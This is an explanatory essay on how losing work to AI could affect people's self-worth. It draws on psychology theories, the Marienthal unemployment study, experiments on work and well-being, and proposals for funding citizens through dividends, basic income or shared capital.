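People stake their self-worth on different things, such as academic success, looks, other people's approval or being a good person. Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe, who built a theory on these differences in 2001, call these things contingencies of self-worth. An event affects people's self-esteem only if it bears on something they have staked their self-worth on (Crocker and Park, 2003). The psychologist William James, for example, cared about his success in psychology but not about his skills as a linguist (Park and Maner, 2009). The translator cares about linguistic skill instead.

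Crocker and two colleagues repeatedly measured the self-esteem of college seniors as they heard back from graduate schools. Acceptances and rejections changed self-esteem more in students who based their self-worth on academic success. In *The Costs of Seeking Self-Esteem*, Crocker (2002) followed 642 first-year students and found that what they based their self-worth on also affected how they spent their time. She argues that self-worth that depends on constant outside validation is unreliable and a burden to maintain.

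Leary doubts that people differ as much as this. Wake Forest University's *Who cares what others think?* (2003) describes two experiments in which students filled in questionnaires about themselves and then learned whether others in their group wanted to get to know them. Some had said beforehand that other people's opinions did not affect their self-esteem, but approval and disapproval affected them just as much as the other students. Park and Crocker (2008) replied that rejection distresses people in general, but that some are more vulnerable because of what they have staked their self-worth on. An experiment reported by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives this some support. People who tend to detach themselves from negative feedback lost less self-esteem than others did when players excluded them from a computerised ball game.

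Leary's experiments are stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against the theory. They suggest that people are bad at knowing what their self-worth depends on, but they don't suggest that it depends on the same things for everyone. The translator may be wrong when she says, quite sincerely, that she never cared what publishers thought.

A meta-analysis by Dapp et al. (2022) found that how people rated themselves in a particular domain predicted their later overall self-esteem, with effects of 0.05 to 0.19, in every domain except verbal abilities. That exception may not mean that losing her advantage with words would barely affect her self-esteem. Few people earn a living from their verbal skill, and Crocker would expect it to have little effect on people who don't base their self-worth on it.

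On this theory, her best hope is to base her self-worth on something else, and there are signs that people do this readily. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* reports experiments in which people who had read about automation emphasised their creative skills when applying for a hypothetical job. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 people and found that when robots seemed more capable of acting on their own, people rated that ability as less important to being human. Giving up something one has been proud of for twenty years is presumably much harder than changing a survey answer, and someone who bases her self-worth on creativity instead may have to change again when machines get better at creative work.

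### Competence, autonomy and being relied on

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that, to do well, people need to feel effective at what they do (competence), act willingly and not under pressure (autonomy), and feel close to others (relatedness). Self-esteem has no special function in this theory. It is healthy when a person's surroundings meet those needs, and fragile when the person has to keep earning it. If the translator could think well of herself only while she was outstanding, Deci and Ryan would say that her self-esteem was already fragile before the software arrived.

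People can feel competent without being better than a machine, even when they are doing something difficult that a computer does in a second. How the machine takes part in the work matters more. *The New Social Image* (2026) reports an experiment with video scenarios in which people imagined working alongside a competent AI. They rated their self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to do the job, at 5.79 on average when the AI rarely took the initiative and 4.21 when an equally competent AI kept acting on its own. They also felt less accountable for the work when the AI kept acting on its own. An abstract on beSpacific, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, reports similar results. In an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270, relying on AI lowered people's self-efficacy, their feeling that the work was theirs and their sense of its meaning, while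 working actively with the AI softened these effects.

These results come from imagined jobs, which are a poor substitute for real ones, but they suggest a kind of harm that the other theories would miss. A translator who keeps her job but spends all day approving machine drafts may be worse off than one who has lost her job and chooses her own projects. *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers* (Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge, 2026) describes employees who see generative AI as a threat to all three needs at once and quietly resist it.

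In 1981, the sociologist Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough introduced the idea of mattering, which they defined as believing that others pay attention to us, care what happens to us and depend on us. In surveys of American adolescents, they found that those who felt they mattered to their parents had higher self-esteem and were less depressed. Surveys like these don't show whether the feeling of mattering comes first, since a depressed teenager may wrongly conclude that nobody cares.

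Mattering differs from acceptance because it includes being relied on. A house guest can be very welcome without anybody depending on him. Rosenberg and McCullough thought retirement could hurt because people are no longer relied on. Leary's gauge could read high for the translator, since her friends enjoy her company, but she could still feel that she no longer mattered. Better and cheaper machines threaten this form of self-worth wherever others wanted only the result of someone's work, but less where people want a particular person, as a child wants its own mother at bedtime.

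### Whom people compare themselves with

The translator's opinion of her own ability depends on whom she compares herself with. Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people want to know how able they are and, where they have no objective measure, compare themselves with others. He also proposed that the urge to compare weakens as the gap in ability widens. This would explain why Amodei can enjoy cycling up a mountain even though other riders are much faster. It also suggests that machines may hurt people's self-worth most while they are about as good as people, and less once they are so far ahead that comparison seems silly.

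Abraham Tesser argued that closeness also matters, because being outdone hurts most when someone close to us excels at something we care about. If we don't care about it, we can enjoy a friend's success and even boast of it. He and Jonathan Smith tested this in 1980 with a word-guessing game in which men gave clues to a friend and to strangers. The men gave the friend easier clues than they gave the strangers when they thought the game was trivial, but harder ones when they believed it measured important abilities. On Tesser's theory, a program's success should hurt the translator less than the success of her old classmate who now wins all the prizes, because she has no friendship with the program.

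Herbert Marsh found the same dependence on nearby rivals in schools, where he called it the big-fish-little-pond effect. In a 2003 study, he and Kit-Tai Hau used data on 103,558 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries. More able pupils had a higher opinion of their academic ability. But between two equally able pupils, the one in the school with stronger classmates tended to rate her own ability lower. The school's level had an average effect of −0.20, and the effect was negative in every country. Pupils know there are cleverer children elsewhere, but they judge themselves mainly against the ones they see. So it matters whether the translator compares herself with the software. If she compares herself only with other translators, she ranks where she did before, because the software has overtaken all of them.

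### Do people compare themselves with machines?

The early evidence was reassuring. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that people who imagined losing their job felt less threat to their self-worth if a robot or software replaced them than if another person did, though they feared more for their economic future. The research consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people, according to W24's *Study finds that employees don't mind being replaced* (2019). The threat to self-worth was smaller even when the replacement was a person who relied on AI. These results fit both Festinger's and Tesser's theories, but the research was done before chatbots wrote fluent prose.

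Newer experiments show that people do compare themselves with AI, though often in their own favour. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 6,801 people in Britain and America. In one, participants read a little-known poem by Robert Frost. Those who believed another survey-taker had written it rated their confidence that they could write a better poem at 2.91 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed AI had written it rated theirs at 3.74. Jokes, stories and drawings gave similar results. In another of the experiments, people who believed they had just read an AI's cartoon caption thought their own captions funnier, but independent raters saw no difference.

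People's low opinion of AI seems to explain the boost. The boost disappeared when the text was a factual paragraph about rain, which participants thought AI and people could write equally well. People's confidence fell when the researchers described an AI as emotionally deep or authentic, just as it did when they described a human writer that way. So people can see a machine as a rival, and the boost lasts only while they believe they are better than it. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The translator can't rely on this boost anyway, because her publishers have already compared her with AI.

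AI can also change how people compare with one another. In five studies, Simantov-Nachlieli (2024) found that people who ranked above their peers at a task were more averse to adopting a powerful AI tool for it. One likely reason is that a good tool removes the advantage of people who were already good without it. The translator might resent that a careless colleague now delivers work as clean as hers, even if she never thinks of the software as a rival.

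Being outperformed doesn't always discourage people. Spatola and Normand (2020), in *Human vs. machine*, told participants that an artificial agent had beaten them on a mental test. The participants did better afterwards unless they felt threatened by the agent. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Those who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about losing jobs to it, but also more eager to learn about it.

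One recent experiment is more about whether people feel they matter than whether they feel capable. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some believed a professional had written them and others that AI had. The AI label made the task feel very slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made people 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own, mainly in the Dutch sample, even though they rated the supposed AI slogans as worse. In one of Reich and Teeny's experiments, the AI label had the opposite effect. After reading a story, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. The studies differ in several ways,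 so this is only a guess, but people may feel more able to beat a machine and yet be less inclined to bother when a machine is already doing a useful job.

None of these experiments measured people's self-esteem months after a machine had taken over their trade. Most measured confidence or meaning within minutes. Nobody has a figure for how comparing themselves with translation software affects translators' self-esteem. For comparisons between people, *Whether and how will using social media induce social anxiety?* reports an experiment in which those who compared themselves more with others on social media had self-esteem 0.47 standard deviations lower than a control group.

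### A plan worth carrying out

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described self-respect as a person's conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence that she can carry it out. He thought two things normally support it. The plan should draw on her abilities in demanding ways, because people enjoy using a skill more as it becomes more complex. She also needs associates whom she respects and who appreciate what she does.

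Rawls thought it usually enough for each person to belong to some group that affirms her activities and has standards suited to its members' abilities. Members don't need to excel by any absolute standard, so a village choir doesn't have to sing as well as an opera chorus. He also expected people to compare themselves mostly with others in their own groups, which makes differences between groups less painful. Marsh's pupils behave much as he expected. On this view, a superhuman translator would threaten a circle of poetry translators no more than the opera chorus threatens the choir.

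The translator's plan, however, was to let readers who knew no Portuguese enjoy Portuguese novels, and the software now does that. She can still translate beautifully, and her friends can admire it, but they would have to affirm a different plan. The choir usually avoids this problem because it doesn't sing to save the village the cost of a recording. Rawls later put more weight on jobs. In a 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that the lack of opportunity for meaningful work destroys citizens' self-respect, and he wanted society to act as employer of last resort.

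### Where the theories disagree

None of these writers discussed translators and AI, so the table shows the most natural inference from each theory about three lives she might lead.

| Theory | No job, but close family and friends | Paid to approve machine translations at the software's pace | Translates poems for ten friends who could get better versions free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leary: acceptance | Little lasting harm | Fine if colleagues value her | Fine |
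| Crocker and Wolfe: stakes | Serious harm until she stakes her worth on something else | Serious harm if she staked it on her own translations | Fine if she cares about doing it well, not about being the best |
| Deci and Ryan: needs | Some harm until she finds a challenge | The worst of the three | The best of the three |
| Rosenberg and McCullough: mattering | Fine if someone relies on her | Fine if her checks really catch errors | Her friends would miss her, but perhaps not the translations |
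| Rawls: plan and associates | Depends on what she plans to do | Poor, unless she thinks the work worthwhile | Good |

The theories disagree most about the job in the middle column. A government that accepted Leary's theory or the research on mattering might subsidise such jobs so that people keep working with colleagues who need them. Deci and Ryan would advise against it unless workers had real control over the task.

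In long-term surveys, relationships predict later self-esteem slightly better than work does. Krauss and Orth (2022), in *Work Experiences and Self-Esteem Development*, combined 30 samples with 53,112 people and found that job satisfaction, success, income and other features of work had effects of only 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.08 for relationships. But these effects were measured when most people could find another job, and we can infer little from an average about someone who has relied entirely on one skill. People also don't seem to notice the pattern in themselves. Harris and Orth report that people asked where their self-esteem comes from mention relationships much less often than achievements or personality traits. The translator will probably conclude that she needs something new to excel at, and may give too little thought to the friends she used to see through work.

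## What happens to self-worth when people stop working?

The translator met many of her friends through work, and work structured her day. Social scientists have thought since the 1930s that people get a lot from a job besides pay. The idea comes largely from a team of young psychologists from Vienna who studied a village where almost everyone had lost their job at once.

### A village without work

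Marienthal, about 20 miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. When researchers arrived nearly two years later, only about one family in five had anyone in regular work. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel explain that they wanted statistics as well as close contact with the villagers. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, took down 62 life histories, asked 80 people to fill in time sheets, and went through the records of the library, the shop and the clubs. Everyone on the team had to help the villagers as well as observe them, so they took notes while handing out second-hand clothes, teaching dressmaking and gymnastics, and arranging free visits to a doctor.

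Researchers hidden at a window counted how often people stopped while walking along the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with only 5 of 32 women. Among people who walked without stopping, most of the men went two miles an hour and most of the women three. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. When the researchers asked for an hour-by-hour account of the day, men filled whole hours with things that take five minutes, such as waking the children, and one man wrote of the end of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around."

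The unemployed villagers had more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60%, while those to a lighter paper fell by only 27%, even though the unemployed could buy the Social Democratic paper for less than half the price. The villagers also let their park, which they had once been proud of, become overgrown.

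The women had lost their factory jobs too, but Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", because running a household on very little money filled their days. Many still wanted to go back, and not only for the wages. One said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

The researchers sorted the families by attitude. Those they called "unbroken" still made plans, while those they called "resigned" had reduced what they wanted until they could just bear their situation.

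| Attitude | Share of families | Average monthly income per adult or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 70% | 30 schillings |
| In despair | 2% | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic | 5% | 19 schillings |

The loss of work may not explain everything, because these people were also very poor. Half of their suppers were only coffee and a little bread, according to *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), and hungry people walk slowly. But the women were poor too, and they walked faster, so hunger can't be the whole explanation.

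The study has other weaknesses. Lazarsfeld admitted in 1971 that the team had never explained its sampling and had devised its types by intuition. About 60 people, probably the most energetic, had emigrated, so the village looked more listless than it would have if they had stayed. Clavey (2019) points out that the project came out of the Marxism of interwar Austria. This background makes the main finding slightly more credible, because many Marxists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, but the researchers reported apathy.

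### The latent functions of work

Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory, which Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues summarise in *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019). Pay is the manifest function of a job, the one people have in mind when they apply. The latent functions, which come with the pay, are a structure for the day, contacts outside the family, a share in some common purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Jahoda thought that nearly all jobs, even bad ones, supply these, and that people's mental health suffers when they lose them.

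Marienthal supports some parts of the list better than others. The time sheets are strong evidence for structure and activity, and the decline of the clubs and political parties is fair evidence for shared purpose. The women missed their contacts at the factory. But the men stood around talking for hours, and about 80 of them spent time at the Workmen's Club on an average day, so loneliness is unlikely to explain their condition. The evidence on status is weaker. People seemed ashamed of how long they stayed in bed, and some schoolchildren in the neighbouring villages wrote that they were glad their parents still had work.

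The psychologist David Fryer replied that Jahoda had left out the main harm, which is that unemployment takes away people's control over their own lives. In this view, a man without money or prospects stops planning because he could carry out very few of his plans.

If Fryer is right, a large and secure citizen's dividend would remove most of the harm of losing work, since people could plan their lives as they liked. If Jahoda is right, many people with comfortable incomes would still drift, as the men of Marienthal did, unless something other than a job organised their days. Marienthal can't settle the question, because the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time when the factory closed.

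### How much harm, and does unemployment cause it?

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were more distressed than people with jobs by 0.51 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. About 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The difference appeared in self-esteem as well as in depression and anxiety.

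A gap like this could arise because distressed people lose their jobs more often or find new ones more slowly. Paul and Moser found that both happen, but the effects are weak. They also looked at studies that followed people into and out of work, and at natural experiments such as factory closures. When a factory closes, everyone loses their job regardless of their mental health, so if the whole workforce becomes more distressed, their earlier state of mind can't be the reason. Paul and Moser concluded that unemployment does cause distress.

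Unemployment may affect mental health less than Paul and Moser's headline figure suggests. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, used 38 studies, all of which followed people over time, and found a difference in symptoms of 0.19 standard deviations. Symptoms eased by about as much, or slightly more, when people found work again. They rated the certainty of these findings as low. Unemployment most likely does real harm to the average person, and much more to some people than to others. Paul and Moser found more distress among men than among women, and more among manual workers than among office workers.

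Money seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. Paul and Moser found less harm in countries with more equal incomes and better protection for the unemployed. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies by McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005), found that the amount of unemployment benefit made no difference. It also found that unemployed people's mental health was related to how central work was to their idea of themselves. This fits Crocker and Wolfe's view that people are hurt only in areas on which they base their self-worth.

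### Losing a job and breaking a norm

Unemployed people lack a job, and they also break a norm, since most people think healthy adults should work. To separate the effects of the two, researchers need people who stop breaking the norm without getting a job. Long-term unemployed people do this when they retire. When an unemployed man of 62 becomes a pensioner, his home and his empty days stay the same, but he is no longer expected to work.

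Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed people entering retirement, using a large annual German survey of the same households. They started from a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton that people's well-being depends partly on whether they live up to the norms of their social group. People of working age are expected to have a job, but pensioners are not. If the theory is right, retirement should make unemployed people more satisfied and leave employed people about as satisfied as before.

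Unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. In Hetschko and colleagues' 2011 working paper, people who had been unemployed for at least two years rated their life satisfaction at 6.1 out of 10 in the year before they retired and 6.5 in the year after. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. According to a summary of the published *Changing Identity*, satisfaction rose by 0.18 to 0.35 points more for people who retired from unemployment than for those who retired from work, depending on what the economists adjusted for. The study covers 711 people in the first group and 1,603 in the second.

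The gain could have more ordinary causes, since the incomes of the unemployed rose by about 6% when they retired and they no longer had to look for work. But the gain remained when the economists adjusted for changes in income, and in the working paper they also adjusted for job search and health. It is also unlikely that people simply retired when their lives were already improving, because many had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and in the published study the gain was larger among people who had not chosen when to retire. In the working paper, the gain was mainly among men. Men who had not been unemployed earlier in their lives gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from work, while the figure for women was close to zero.

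Hetschko and colleagues may have overstated the role of lost identity when they wrote on the economics website VoxEU that it seems to account for most of the long-term psychological cost of unemployment. Before retirement, the unemployed were about a point less satisfied than the employed, and retirement closed only a third of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from older differences in income, education and health, but it is hard to be sure how much.

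The same working paper mentions an earlier finding that long-term unemployed Germans felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they spent fewer hours on work they didn't enjoy. But they were much less satisfied when asked about their lives as a whole. This is close to the translator's trouble, although life satisfaction is only an indirect measure of self-worth.

If unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where more people are out of work. Clark (2003) tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, using seven years of British data. Unemployed people reported higher well-being when unemployment was more common in their region, or when their partner or someone else in their household was also out of work. The pattern was far stronger for men. Researchers have since found similar results in Australia, South Africa and Germany.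 In Switzerland, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the strength of the norm by how many people in each region had voted to cut unemployment benefits. Where fewer people had, the gap in happiness between unemployed and working people was smaller.

McKee-Ryan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the unemployment rate made no difference to the harm. Clark's evidence is better on this point because Clark followed the same people as conditions around them changed, while McKee-Ryan and colleagues compared studies from different places and years. High unemployment also makes it harder to find a job, which could cancel out the comfort of knowing that others are out of work too.

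Clark also found that people whose well-being fell the most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. A weaker norm of working would therefore spare people some misery but leave more of them without work. That would be a serious problem if the economy needed their labor, but would hardly matter otherwise.

### Paid work compared with the same money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, assigned jobs at random, which the German and British researchers could not do. Their experiment took place in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment and most have almost nothing to do. They randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Another received the same sum for answering a five-minute survey each week, and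 a control group received 50 taka for the same survey.

The job was to walk round the neighbourhood four times a day and tick off on a picture sheet what 15 neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations wanted to know how refugees spent their time so they could provide better services.

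Compared with the control group, the workers improved by 0.21 units on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures. The cash group improved by 0.06 units, which could have been chance. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers, who typically had no savings, another week of work. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and 55% turned down 200 taka for taking a short survey so that they could work unpaid.

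The researchers then looked for the reason and found little evidence for two of Jahoda's functions, time structure and social contact. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their well-being, and the job led to only about half an extra conversation a day. Neither result is decisive, because even workers without a calendar had some structure, and refugees in a crowded camp already talk to many people.

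Hussam and colleagues measured self-worth by asking people to think of the person who brought the most value to their family, count that person as a ten, and rank themselves on the same scale. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who had only received cash, and men accounted for nearly all of the difference. Work raised men's rankings of themselves and cash alone seemed to lower them, while women's rankings rose with either. The cash group received just as much money as the workers, so the men apparently cared about having earned it. Rosenberg and McCullough would say that the job made these men feel they mattered.

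Eight weeks is a short time, and refugees who have fled a massacre differ from most people in rich countries. Still, this is the best evidence that work can improve people's lives apart from the pay, because chance alone decided who worked.

### One day a week

If work is good for people, a small amount may be enough. Kamerāde and colleagues used British survey data on almost 85,000 people aged 16 to 64 to track how each person's mental health changed as their working hours changed. Unemployed men who started working eight hours a week or less improved by 1.11 points on a 36-point scale of mental health, and unemployed women by 0.93. Beyond that, most groups' mental health differed little whether they worked one day a week or more than five.

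There were exceptions. Men who had been out of the workforce, for instance because of illness, showed no clear improvement on that scale until they worked more than 32 hours, though they did improve on another measure of mental health. Women's life satisfaction didn't jump until they worked about 20 hours, according to the University of Salford. Senhu Wang, one of the researchers, warned in Medical Xpress (2019) that insecure jobs and jobs with disrespectful employers don't bring the same benefit.

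This method can't rule out that people took a small job because they were already feeling better. If the result holds, it is a problem for part of Jahoda's theory. A job of one day a week leaves six days without structure, so if structure were the main benefit, people who work longer hours should be much better off. But eight hours a week are enough for someone to say "I work at the library." The similar benefit from short and long hours suggests that identity, or the sense of being some use, matters more than the number of hours worked.

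These figures make Keynes's idea of sharing out the remaining work look better than it did in 1930. In the *AI 2040* scenario, 17% of Americans still have jobs in 2038. If those jobs were full-time and employers could split each one into five, 85% of Americans could work one day a week, many more than have jobs today. But employers could split only some of them. Five people can share a receptionist's job far more easily than a judge's. People might also think less of a job they knew existed only to keep them occupied.

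### Pensioners and aristocrats

Some groups of people already live without jobs and think well of themselves, and pensioners are the largest of these. The Germans who retired from a job were as satisfied afterwards as before, and Crafts's figures for British pensioners are at least as reassuring. It is therefore hard to believe that adults need a job to value their lives.

But pensioners have a working life to look back on. A translator who retires at 67 can say she translated novels for forty years, and most people will feel she has earned her rest. A translator who loses her work to a machine at 50 can say some of this, but her 20-year-old daughter, who has never had a job, can't say any of it. Many pensioners are also still useful, especially to their grandchildren, and they always knew they would retire.

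The young people of Marienthal are some reason to worry about the daughter. The researchers offered a pair of new trousers for the best essay on "How I see my future", and only 15 people entered. The apprentices described careers in their own trades, while the others wrote about socialism or world revolution and said nothing about what they themselves would do. But they were still expected to get jobs, and a generation that grows up without that expectation might do better.

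Aristocrats came closer to living without work from birth. For centuries in much of Europe, a gentleman lost standing if he worked for pay. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich displayed their idleness because it proved their rank. So a society can teach people from childhood to be proud of not having a job, and the norm that makes unemployed Germans miserable is not a fixed part of human nature.

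It is less clear that a society can teach this to everyone. Aristocrats were proud of being idle because most people had to work, and that contrast disappears when nobody works. Many aristocrats also weren't idle. They ran estates, commanded regiments and sat as magistrates, and their tenants and servants depended on them. This fits Keynes's remark about duties and ties. There were no surveys of self-esteem among eighteenth-century aristocrats, so all this rests on what they and their critics wrote.

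### What carries over to mass joblessness

The shame of being out of work should shrink as more people share it. This happened to some extent even in Marienthal. One woman recalled that at first she thought her husband was the only man who couldn't find work, and kept sending him out to look. The researchers suspected that despair would come sooner in places where only some people had lost their jobs. Clark's data also support this, but they cover ordinary levels of unemployment and may not apply to a country where five adults in six have no job.

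The shame probably won't shrink steadily. The hardest years may come when about half of adults still work, because the norm of working will still be strong and millions of people will be breaking it. Governments could shorten that period. The German pensioners felt better after moving into a respected category that the state had created. A state could create another for people whose trades have disappeared, provided its name didn't sound like a euphemism for "useless".

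People without work need not be poor, as they were in Marienthal, if governments pay a decent dividend. Trials of guaranteed income show more directly what money does for people without work, though most participants have neighbours who still go to work. It is harder to predict whether people would drift. The men of Marienthal couldn't organise their days, but they were also hungry, and hardly any of them still believed that the factory would reopen. Pensioners with enough money mostly manage to organise theirs. Some people would probably drift for years. Lazarsfeld came to think that public work schemes protected people from this better than the dole did, and a recent job guarantee in Marienthal put that idea into practice.

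The need to be useful to somebody is the most worrying one, because nobody has studied people who were no longer useful to anyone. The women of Marienthal had households to run, and pensioners have grandchildren. Even the refugees had families who needed what they could earn. A job that paid $5.30 a week made a man feel worth more to his family. It is hard to see how such a job could do the same for a man whose wife and adult children each receive a million dollars a year.

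## Can people be provided for without work, and does unearned income protect self-worth?

A family can live on a million dollars a year without working only if someone collects the money and keeps paying it out. Governments designed their tax systems for countries where most adults earn wages, and their benefits for people who are old, young, ill or between jobs. If wages stopped supporting most people, governments would need new sources of revenue, and whoever controlled AI would need a reason to keep sharing the income from it.

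### Why wages might not be enough

Machines have mostly raised wages in the long run, because somebody had to operate them. An excavator driver is worth far more to a builder than a man with a shovel. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that advanced enough AI would make capital, such as machines and software, a substitute for labour. A firm that wanted more work done could then buy more machines without hiring anyone to operate them.

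*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives three reasons why wages could fall a long way, taken from Matthew Barnett's writing for the research group Epoch AI. First, if AI adds a vast number of workers, capital becomes scarce, and one more worker of any kind adds little. Second, owners of things nobody can make more of, such as land, take a growing share of income. Third, an AI can work for less than the price of a person's food. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. Even a much smaller fall could cause trouble, since a wage that buys food may not pay the rent.

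In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that rich countries already know how to support people without jobs, and that more productive machines make this easier. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, full-time carers or out of work for some other reason. The methods for supporting them do exist, but today's pensioners and children live largely on what other people earn, through taxes or within the family, and that money would shrink along with wages.

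Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how the main taxes could stop working one after another. In the first stage, people earn less but still account for most consumption, so taxes on wages raise less while taxes on what people buy keep working. In the second, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources, so taxes on what people buy become less important too. Governments would then depend on taxing capital, which its owners can often move abroad.

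A government could also charge for the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on "token taxes", surcharges that customers pay when they buy the use of a model. They think governments could enforce these with their existing methods for overseeing computing power. A tax on sales would miss a company that runs its own models in-house, unless the law treated that as a sale. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes an essay in which Amodei prefers to fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

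### Cash, shares and computing power

People disagree at least as much about what to hand out. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets aside how governments raise the money and sorts the proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the money.

| Proposal | What people receive | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | Nothing |
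| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on capital that the state owns | The same votes, in a state that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, which the law may stop them selling | Their votes as shareholders, wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down some of the equipment | Whether part of the economy runs |

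The kill switch would replace the strike, because workers can now stop production by staying at home but lose that power once robots do the work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. They include it mainly to show how far control could go.

Two other proposals would give people something more specific than cash. Universal basic services would make food and housing free, as some countries already do with schools and hospitals. According to Knight, Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and that he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power to use or sell. Unlike a fixed payment, that share could gain value as AI improved, but most people would presumably sell theirs and receive a cash income that varied with the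 market.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to provide people with capital rather than a basic income, which they could use to buy capital if they wanted it. People who are used to living off their labour might save too little. A large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. And if a few people owned nearly all the robots, they could gain too much political power, so widespread ownership protects everyone. The third reason seems the best. Someone who sells their shares to pay for a holiday also slightly reduces their neighbours' protection, and the law stops people from selling their votes for much the same reason.

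In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), written for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas assess eleven policies. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). Jacobs and Imas use four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare, whether it would hold up in very different economic futures, and whether a government could carry it out. These criteria can conflict. A generous monthly cheque protects people's welfare, but it adds little to their power if a government can cancel it at will.

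*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, covers 24 policies and recommends introducing them in stages, starting with a negative income tax. This gives people with no earnings a fixed sum, which shrinks as they earn. If the sum were $17,600 and the government withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive $12,600, and payments would stop at earnings of $35,200. While most people still work, this costs much less than sending everyone a cheque. If nobody worked, everyone would receive the full sum, and the policy would become a basic income without a new law. That is an advantage when nobody knows how many jobs will go. The paper's ranking of the policies comes from an automated evaluation by several software agents, which is a reason not to rely on the exact order.

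Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also links policy to the unemployment rate. At 10% unemployment, it mainly proposes expanding unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, it lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, but Anthropic is less sure which of these would be right.

### What a citizen's dividend comes to

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If the government claimed 20% of that and shared it equally among 340 million people, each would receive about $17,600 a year:

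0.20 × $30 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $17,600

A family of four would get about $70,000 and could live on it in most of the country, but a single person in New York could not live on their share. The dividend would cost $6 trillion, more than all federal taxes now raise. Federal taxes would therefore have to more than double unless the dividend replaced existing programmes such as public pensions.

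If the government funded a dividend worth 20% of output entirely by taxing the owners of capital, it would take half their income, since they receive roughly two-fifths of American income. If AI raised their share to nine-tenths, the same dividend would take 22% of their income. The dividend would therefore become more affordable as people came to need it more, at least for a government that is still able to tax capital.

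Growth matters even more. If output rose tenfold, with prices and population unchanged, a 20% claim would pay each person about $176,000. Or the government could keep paying $17,600 and claim only 2% of output. But a tenfold rise takes 116 years if the economy grows by 2% a year, 47 years at 5%, and less than six years at 50%, the kind of growth behind the huge dividends in *AI 2040*.

Tenfold growth also wouldn't change anyone's share of output. Output per person would be about $880,000, and someone living only on the dividend would still receive a fifth of that. She would be rich by today's standards but could feel poor next to people who owned stock in AI companies.

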